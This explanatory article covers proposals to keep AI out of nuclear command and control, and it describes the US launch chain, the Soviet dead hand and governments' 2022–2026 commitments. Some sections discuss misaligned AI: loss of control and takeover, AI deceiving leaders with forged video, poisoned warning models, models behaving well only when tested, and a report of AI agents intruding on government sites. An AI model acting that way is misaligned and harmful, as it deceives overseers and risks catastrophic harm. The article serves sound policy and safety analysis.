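# Keeping AI out of nuclear command as a safeguard against misaligned or uncontrolled AI

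## Nuclear command and what losing control of AI means

Keeping AI out of nuclear command means that governments do not let artificial intelligence decide on the use of nuclear weapons or, in stricter versions, take any part in it. Such a rule or shared expectation is an exclusion norm, and the presidents of the United States and China endorsed a form of it in November 2024. Some supporters worry about faulty machines and short warning times. Others fear that advanced AI could one day escape human control, so they want to keep it away from nuclear weapons. But the norm works on governments, which choose what goes into their command systems. Its effect on an AI that nobody controls depends on how a launch order comes about and on what people mean by losing control.

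### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry the order to the forces. Public accounts describe the American system step by step. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems, which were added piecemeal over decades. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner's *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025), India and Pakistan place the decision under collective bodies led by the prime minister, and China runs a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to refit.

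Suppose a country fires long-range missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the US-Canadian warning command NORAD, to U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Up to this point, the work is largely automatic.

Software and people both assess a possible attack. An automated system merges the sensor feeds and characterises the threat, while other programs calculate trajectories, likely impact points and the time left. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then judge how confident they are that the attack is real and report to their commanders. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This fits poorly with the timings in *All the King's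 Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), which reconstructs the process partly from interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander. Ground radars can confirm a missile only about ten minutes after launch, but the president might hear of it within a few minutes and might decide before the radars can confirm it.

Officers then hold a conference, normally bringing in more and more senior people until someone asks for the president, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president straight away. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the options, most of which planners and lawyers prepared long before and keep up to date. Programs in the command centres already track the readiness of the forces and display options with their consequences. These programs are decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options,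 for a human who decides.

The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast would take perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after allowing time for detection, conferring and launching, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

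To give the order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president but does not launch the weapons. The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Software composes the message once a human has decided, and the centre could send it within about a minute.

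Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Land-based missiles can launch in as little as two minutes. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and the officers of a crew turn their keys together as a "vote" to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused, and nobody could recall them.

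People have to act at several points, but their jobs differ. The warning teams and the president exercise judgement. The crews check that an order is authentic, and Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground bunker have practically no information about why it was given. Kehler expects that if the president, unprompted, asked for a strike on a quiet day, senior officers would slow things down with questions. The crews would hardly be in a position to ask any. "Human in the loop" generally means that a system cannot act until a person approves. But a person who approves because the codes match provides a different safeguard from one who has weighed the evidence, and even that person sees the evidence mostly through software.

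### Always and never

A nuclear command system must always allow the military to carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the conditions, and must never allow a weapon to launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call this the "always/never" requirement. The U.S. Department of Defense also lists theft and loss of control of the weapons among the things to prevent.

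The demands conflict. Locks on the weapons and keys that two officers must turn together serve "never". Airborne command posts that can fire land-based missiles after an enemy has destroyed the launch centres serve "always", and so does the rule that votes from two of the five crews are enough to launch. Requiring all five would make a wrongful launch harder, but one destroyed bunker or one reluctant officer could then block a lawful order. The military puts numbers on the "always" side. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction, released under freedom of information law, that treats NC3 as something to test and gives command procedures a reliability figure, expressed as a probability about what the crews will do.

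Knight-Boyle judges the American system strong against accidental and unauthorised launch but much less protected against an authorised order based on a mistake, which leaves a gap in "never". Protection against such an order depends entirely on the people near the top, because a president who believes a false alarm can order a strike without breaking a lock or forging a code. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Analysts still disagree about how much the option of a prompt launch adds to the danger, since a president may also choose to wait.

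### The dead hand

The Soviet Union took the "always" demand further than any other country is known to have. Its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill everyone with the authority to retaliate, so in the 1970s Soviet engineers devised a system, known as "Perimeter" or "dead hand", to retaliate even if that happened.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gives the most detailed description of the system. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and checked key details with American officials. In a crisis, the general staff (the highest military body) would send a special radio station a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which enabled the station to act alone. Instruments would then monitor for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If they detected both, the system would assemble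 a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting orders directly to the missiles without involving the local crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched a test in which two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, and initially saw nothing unusual in it. The first was a communications rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. Its signal launched the second, a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which flew towards Kamchatka.

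Accounts differ on whether a person held the last step. In Blair's, a small team at the radio station had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. Andersen doesn't mention the team in his *Atlantic* essay, *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. ABC News, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's history of the arms race, reports in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that once the conditions were met, authority returned to officers in a bunker, who would launch the command missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 *Wired* report, gives a similar account but with a single man at the button. These may be descriptions of the same crew, but they leave open whether the crew had a real choice. If it had none, the last human decision came when the general staff switched the system on, before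 anyone could know whether an attack would follow.

The system's current state is also unclear. According to Andersen, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander claimed in 2018 that it had been improved. Both men had reason to promote the system as a deterrent. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but he was sure it rose in a crisis.

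None of this involved AI in the present sense. The dead hand followed a few fixed rules and had no aims. But it shows that a nuclear power has been willing to automate a large part of retaliation when it feared for its leaders' survival. The United States had the same fear but relied on people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

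### Misalignment, loss of control and takeover

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The term describes only the system's aims, so it also covers systems with little power to do harm, such as a program that can only play board games.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter, whether this happens suddenly or through gradual delegation. Writers do not agree on the term. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that most of the literature uses it to mean a failure to constrain the AI itself. They instead define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, humans can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. A war that began with a software fault in a warning system would count as loss of control,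 even if engineers could have switched the software off at any time. The narrower meaning suits the dispute about nuclear command better, because that dispute is about AI systems that people cannot switch off.

Takeover is loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes, with or without anything resembling a coup. Chin and colleagues review a paper by Bales that distinguishes among AI systems that actively exercise power over people, systems that undermine people's ability to get what they want, and systems that come to play the key part in settling humanity's future. They also discuss work by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a slower process in which economies, culture and states drift away from human preferences as AI takes over more of their work. That drift is loss of control, and it is also takeover if AI systems end up with decisive power.

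Discussions of nuclear risk tend to run together three situations that call for different remedies.

In one kind of failure, an AI makes a mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) gives the example of an early-warning algorithm. Because there is almost no real data on nuclear attacks, engineers might train it on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It could then learn patterns peculiar to the simulations and mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. Such a system does its assigned job badly but does not resist repair, so the difficulty is noticing the fault in time.

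In another scenario, an AI pursues its own aims. Andersen recalls a game-playing AI that had learned to collect keys and open treasure chests. When engineers changed the game so that there were more keys than chests, it began to hoard keys, many of them useless. He also imagines an AI that commands conventional forces and has no authority over nuclear weapons, but steers a battle towards a nuclear launch because this would serve its goals. He calls such scenarios far-flung and not imminent. If one did arise, finding the fault would not be enough to fix it, because a capable system might treat the people trying to correct it as an obstacle.

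People may also hand over authority step by step, even if the AI has no fault. In Andersen's scenario, an AI performs well in lesser military roles for a decade or more before a president loads command algorithms on the first day in office. Artificial escalation, in which rival states' AI systems react to each other faster than people can judge, could add to the pressure to hand over authority.

The situations can overlap. Authority given to a reliable system becomes dangerous if a later version makes errors or turns out to have aims of its own. An officer may also be unable to tell whether a false alarm came from a faulty algorithm or from a system trying to deceive.

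### Formal integration and bypass routes

Formal integration means that a government deliberately places an AI system inside NC3. A government might install a machine-learning model in its warning network to merge satellite and radar data and reduce false alarms. How far this has gone is uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration was under way. They acknowledge that they are inferring from open sources, and some of their evidence is weak, since the partnerships they cite between AI companies and nuclear weapons laboratories concern research and risk evaluation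 rather than command. But they also cite the STRATCOM commander, who called AI "central" to modernising NC3, and Shanahan himself quotes the same officer on using AI to speed up decision-making. Shanahan's claim is more plausible for the launch decision than for the software that supports it.

A bypass route is a way for an AI to cause nuclear use, or to take power, without being formally integrated into nuclear command. Examples include breaking into computer networks and deceiving people. Shanahan mentions fabricated audio or video of a political or military leader, released by a hostile state during a crisis. A misaligned AI with access to the same tools could do this too, and the forgery could reach a president's advisers even if no nuclear command system contained any AI. An AI might also gain power by a bypass route that does not involve nuclear weapons.

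The boundary of NC3 is less clear in practice. An intelligence analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports on a rival's army, and the summary might pass through several hands into a briefing on nuclear options. AI would then have contributed to the briefing even though no government had placed it inside NC3, and the people at the briefing might not know it was involved.

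## What governments have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

Since 2022, governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, which differ in what they reserve for humans. Some cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover warning systems or the passing on of orders. All are political declarations except one US law, which sets out policy only for the United States. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and China have each joined at least one declaration on human control. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined none of those described below.

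| Commitment | Who is bound | Law or declaration | What it reserves to humans | Is decision support covered? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power statement, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Declaration | Control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Partly, where it is "critical" | Nobody outside |
| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | United States | Law, but a statement of policy | Positive human actions in executing the president's decisions | Not by name | Congress |
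| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Declaration | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Nobody outside |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nobody legally; mainly addressed to nuclear-armed states | Recommendation | Control and oversight of NC3 | Yes, as part of NC3 | Nobody; voluntary reporting |
| Trump–Xi outcomes, September 2026 | United States, China | Separate official accounts | No specific act; in the Chinese account, AI stays under human control | No | Nobody outside |
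| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States, China, according to a US minister | Spoken account, no published text | A human role in major military actions | Unclear | Nobody outside |

### Informing, deciding and executing

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The three countries promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers stages before a leader decides, so a government that replaced its warning teams with an AI model would struggle to show that it was keeping the promise. No nuclear-armed state has joined a broader declaration.

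The promise's scope depends on which actions count as critical, which the three governments left to their own judgement. The United States evidently saw no conflict between the promise and the software that already merges its sensor data. By the same reasoning, it could replace that software with a machine-learning model and keep the officers who assess the output. They would still be involved, but they would be judging information merged by a different and perhaps less predictable program.

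Three years later, UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quoted the same wording but credited it only to France and Britain, without explaining why it left out the United States. The omission does not show that the United States has dropped the promise, and Congress had meanwhile put a related principle into law.

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets American defence policy, declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that executing a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". On an ordinary reading, a positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning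 a key, so a system that launched unless somebody stopped it would not meet the requirement.

Section 1638 therefore deals mostly with what happens after the president has decided. A president could accept an AI's recommendation without question, read out the code on the "biscuit" (the card used to authenticate a launch order) and still comply, as long as the message was genuine and the crews took the required actions. The section also has modest legal force, because Congress wrote "should" and framed it as policy. But American legislators can question officials about it and withhold money, which no foreign government can do.

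China made its commitment on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is probably the best-known of the commitments and one of the narrowest, because it covers the decision but not the warning that prompts it, the options that staff present to the leader, or the transmission of the order.

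War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI in early warning and decision support could raise the risk of escalation even if neither the United States nor China hands launch authority to a machine. One of its examples is a false, AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly came close to starting a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. Even if such a report had led to a nuclear strike, both governments could truthfully have said that a human made the decision.

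The dead hand, the Soviet system for automatic retaliation, is a useful test of these wordings, although Russia has accepted none of them. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a government could claim that the general staff made the decision when it switched the system on. Under section 1638, it could even cite the radio station team's "mechanical procedures" as a positive human action. The 2022 wording would be harder to get around, because the system left the local crews out of executing the launch. Under most of these texts, a government could automate retaliation without openly breaking its word.

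### Resolution 80/23 and the nuclear-armed states

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its record. The resolution is not legally binding, but it "demands" that human control and oversight continue over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". Because the demand applies to whole systems, it covers decision support as well as the launch decision.

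The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies that explicitly affirm this control. Under these policies, NC3 systems that contain AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly asked governments to explain how they put the policies into practice, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". It accepted that AI will enter nuclear command and asked for people to supervise it, rather than for the complete exclusion that some campaigners want.

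In the preamble, the Assembly worried that AI could distort the setting in which people make decisions and shorten the time they have to make them. It also worried that AI could malfunction, let an intruder in, or produce hallucinations, meaning false output that looks plausible. These are the faults of a tool that works badly or is attacked. The Assembly did not raise the possibility of an AI that pursues its own aims.

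None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, list France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the nine votes against, and China, India and Pakistan among the abstentions. They also summarise the reasons that several governments gave:

- France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3.
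- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves.
- China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, although it abstained.
- Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond NC3, and complained that it overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and what they disclose.

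Mennesson and Harjani give no reasons for the votes of India, Israel or North Korea. They suggest that the four recognised nuclear-weapon states that voted against wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This is plausible, but inferred from the votes. France and Britain opposed a resolution that took note of their own policy on human control, so their votes are weak evidence that they want machines to decide. The objection about benefits is more informative because it shows that three governments that promise human control also want to keep the option of using AI in the systems around the decision.

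The United States made a different and much broader objection to another resolution, on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved drafts of both resolutions on 6 November 2025. The nuclear draft passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the general one by 166 to 5 with five abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the general draft.

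Klare treats the two American votes as parts of one outlook, and he may well be right. But the warning about global governance concerned the general resolution. It cannot explain how Britain and France voted on the nuclear resolution, since neither voted against the general one.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

The subject came up again in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis*. The White House then published a fact sheet that listed two outcomes on AI.

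The United States and China have promised a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US government calls these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government uses "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* said the details of the incident channel were still to be settled.

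A separate Chinese account of the September meeting included the statement "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks interprets this as echoing the 2024 statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese sentence instead concerns control over AI itself. This is closer to the fear of losing control of AI, but the sentence does not mention nuclear weapons or reserve any particular act for a human.

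The dialogue and the channel are best understood as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misreading each other. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about election interference. Governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

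Trump and Xi met again in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main public source on what they agreed about military AI is an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

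Bessent's versions differ in scope. Requiring human involvement in "any" military decision that AI makes could cover the targeting of a single drone, while requiring it only for "major" operations would leave out many decisions. Nobody has said which operations count as major. A nuclear strike would count under any definition, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves whatever the AI recommends is still involved.

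Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This proposal from one leader to the other neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account of a rule for major military actions.

Trump gave yet another account of the outcome, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He gave no details or date, and his wording suggests the guardrails were still to come. During the same visit, he had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two remarks are compatible if he prefers a deal between two powers to wider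 rules, but they give little idea of what the guardrails would contain.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the following week that none of the written statements released after the talks contained the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. The evidence shows at most that a senior American official described an understanding about human involvement, and that China's leader publicly favours human control of AI.

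On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also issued a joint declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin. Its four points, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), do not mention AI. In the last point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue could cover AI in nuclear command and would include Russia, which has stayed out of the other declarations, but the leaders set no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

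Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026), a preview of that meeting, describes growing contact between the two militaries, including two days of talks on crisis communications in early November and work on a memorandum about preventing accidents. It reports no new agreement on AI.

### Checking software inside nuclear command

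China and the United States would find it much harder to check each other's promises about software than promises about missiles, which governments have some experience verifying. Satellites can photograph silos, and under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. But a computer that runs a few fixed rules looks the same from outside as one that runs a neural network, and both may sit in a bunker that no foreigner can enter.

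An inspector would need to see the code, the trained model and the model's connections to other systems. A government that allowed this would show a rival how its warning system works and where to attack it. Even a thorough inspection would cover only the version installed that day, and engineers could load another after the inspectors left.

Watching people use the system would help inspectors only a little. They might see an officer approve each step during an exercise, but they would not learn whether the officer ever overrules the system or whether a hidden setting lets it carry on without approval. They would also need to agree on what to look for, and Mennesson and Harjani point out that governments have yet to define human control or decide what qualifies as oversight.

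This could take a long time, judging by the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that in 2025 most states in the talks endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", because control and judgement serve different purposes. States still disagreed on whether international humanitarian law already requires them. The nuclear commitments call for control, oversight, involvement or action, but none of the passages above expressly calls for judgement. People can exercise a form of control with hardly any judgement, as launch crews do.

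A government may also struggle to verify its own systems. Real data on nuclear attacks is scarce, and Mennesson and Harjani warn that an attacker could poison the training data, for example so that the model ignores a particular threat, and that the damage could stay hidden until a crisis. The secrecy that protects NC3 from outsiders also reduces the number of people who might notice the damage. So a government could sincerely report that humans were in control while those humans relied on information that somebody had corrupted.

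Without inspections, the only available check is what governments disclose. Legislators and officers can hold their government to a published policy, and the policy may influence what engineers build. It gives a rival much less assurance, particularly in a crisis, when the rival has the most reason to suspect that it no longer applies.

### Promises by states

Better inspections would still leave a gap, because these commitments cover what states deploy and how they use it, and no AI system is a party to them. Even if every nuclear-armed state accepted and obeyed the wording of resolution 80/23, an AI could, for example, use a forged video to convince a president that an attack was coming. If the president then ordered a strike, the state would have kept its promise on the launch decision, because a human had made it.

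The Chinese call to keep AI itself under human control is broader, but it assigns no duties. A government that endorsed it would not know which systems to supervise, or what to do if a company in its territory lost control of one. Proposals for wider rules are meant to set out such duties.

The incident channel might be more useful in practice, at least after something has gone wrong. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, intruded on an Australian government portal and several US government sites. If American agents got into a Chinese military network in the same way, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But Washington would first have to find out that the agents were responsible, and Beijing would have to believe its explanation.

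## The case for exclusion as a safeguard against uncontrolled AI

The UN General Assembly explained its concern about AI in nuclear command by listing ways a tool can fail: malfunction, intrusion and false output. Many campaigners and scientists who want stricter rules also worry that people could lose control of AI itself. They present the exclusion norm as a defence against both dangers, though for different reasons in each case.

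### Who asks for exclusion, and in what words

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, including nuclear war and advanced AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter urging AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to TIME. In July the institute released a film about AI in nuclear command. In November its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023) recommended that the United States "prohibit or place extremely stringent constraints" on AI in the most dangerous military decisions.

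They would minimise advanced AI where safer alternatives exist, rather than ban it completely, and would require people to understand how any remaining system reaches its results. They also wanted "meaningful human control" at each step of a nuclear decision, because they thought a person involved only at the end would be unlikely to prevent escalation. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a review of other people's work rather than a statement of the institute's position, explains that this means people would choose whether to use nuclear weapons, as well as the targets, time, place and manner of use.

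In September 2025 two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses or behaviours that are banned under all circumstances.

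The text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not mention nuclear weapons, but in their FAQ the organisers list a ban on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI first among possible red lines. They offer the ban as an example and do not endorse any specific red line, so signing the call does not imply support for the exclusion norm. They also say that the United States and China have already accepted the principle. This is only partly right, because the two countries' 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the rest of command and control.

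The most direct appeal came in July 2026 from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, a three-day meeting at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo. More than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command but does not define "reckless", so a government that wanted AI in its warning system could claim that its own plans were careful.

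In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to the same assembly, Kimball (2026) was more exact. He heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on weapons. He would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets. Unlike recklessness, a physical connection is something an inspector could at least look for.

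These appeals often don't separate the danger of an AI that makes mistakes from the danger of one that pursues its own aims. The laureates demanded human control, then asked nuclear-armed states to review their forces for vulnerability to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI", which could mean a hacker using AI tools or an AI acting for itself. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that the institute made its film to show how AI could drive escalation faster than people can judge it. Later in the interview he named human extinction as his biggest concern about AI, but the film's plot, as the institute describes it, does not require an AI with its own aims. The main arguments for exclusion are easier to assess one at a time, partly because advocates tend to state only parts of them.

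### A launch that nobody can undo

The first argument starts from the fact that a nuclear strike is irreversible:

1. Nobody can recall a missile after launch or reverse the deaths that it causes.
2. Engineers cannot yet show that an advanced AI system is reliable enough for nuclear decisions, or that it has only the aims they intended.
3. Nobody should give a system that may be unreliable or misaligned the means to cause an irreversible catastrophe.
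4. Therefore, no AI system should be able to cause a nuclear launch.

Chaudhry and Klein support the second premise partly by pointing to the scarcity of real data on nuclear attacks. They add that researchers cannot fully trace how advanced AI systems reach their conclusions, and that missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to check those conclusions independently. AI has become far more capable since 2023, but those advances have not produced any data on nuclear war. In 2026, Kimball still counted the opacity of AI systems among the main objections.

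The usual way to deal with an unreliable system is to add another one. Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 assessments. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong in one of every million. At one assessment a minute, that is about one joint false alarm every two years. Officers can tolerate this rate as long as they have time to recognise the alarm as false, but it would be intolerable if the systems could launch missiles themselves.

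Even the low rate is in doubt if the AI is misaligned. The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, but two copies of one model could share an unintended aim and deliberately issue the same false report. Engineers would also learn less from testing, since a capable system might behave well whenever it recognised a test. The argument therefore applies to both error and misalignment, but it is stronger for misalignment because the standard remedies work less well.

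Some uses of AI in nuclear command might make nuclear war less likely, especially better communications, according to an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, cited in the Future of Life Institute's review. The analysis found that most uses had uncertain or harmful effects. But if a program did help officers to recognise a false alarm, removing it would make an irreversible mistake more likely. Irreversibility is a powerful reason to deny AI any means of launching a weapon. Whether to exclude software that only advises people depends on whether they make fewer mistakes with it or without it. Advocates of exclusion have also considered the benefits of AI, and the Future of Life Institute co-hosted a roundtable in February 2026 that considered how it might reduce nuclear risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear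 Risks* (2026).

### Machines that react to machines

Chaudhry and Klein also warn of "artificial escalation", a spiral of escalation between rival states' AI systems. An imaginary crisis over Taiwan illustrates how it could develop.

Suppose Chinese warships leave port, and an American system classifies the movement as preparation for an attack and recommends putting bombers on alert. The commanders have a few minutes and no better information, so they approve. A Chinese system detects the bombers and recommends moving mobile missiles out of their bases, and Chinese officers approve for similar reasons. The American system then counts the missile movements as further evidence of an attack, even though they were a response to the American alert. Each round gives commanders more alarming information and less time. Although people have approved every step, one side eventually fears that it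 will lose its weapons unless it strikes first.

The argument for exclusion generalises from this kind of case:

1. If rivals both use AI to judge each other's moves, the output of each system becomes part of the other's input, and alarm can feed on itself.
2. A government that expects its rival to act at machine speed will fear the cost of delay, so its commanders will defer to their own system.
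3. The more they defer, the less time they have to talk to the other side or to notice a mistake.
4. Therefore, rival nuclear powers should keep AI out of decisions that could lead to nuclear use, preferably by agreement.

*Artificial Escalation*, a short film the Future of Life Institute released in July 2023, tells a similar story. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have installed AI throughout NC3 to give commanders better intelligence and more time. Instead, events speed up, and American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders cannot work out what is happening soon enough to stop it.

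The film is not evidence that this would happen, but *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023), an op-ed about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a real precedent. In the "flash crash" of 2010, competing trading algorithms wiped trillions of dollars off the American stock market in under an hour. The crash supports the first premise, because it shows that automated systems can drive each other to extremes that nobody intended. It offers less support for the others, because the trading programs could buy and sell without asking anyone, and the market recovered much of the loss the same day. On deference, Chaudhry and Klein write that studies suggest people are unlikely to contradict an AI that reports an enemy launch. This is a plausible account of how commanders would behave, but the source they cite is a BBC News article about excessive trust in machines, and they offer no evidence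 from commanders.

The institute's review quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, which thought a promise could help even if nobody could verify it. The commission compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma and reasoned that countries would have less incentive to build risky command systems if they were confident that others were not building them. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, however, each side gains by automating regardless of what the other does, so confidence in a rival's restraint would not remove the incentive to automate. The commission's reasoning better fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too.

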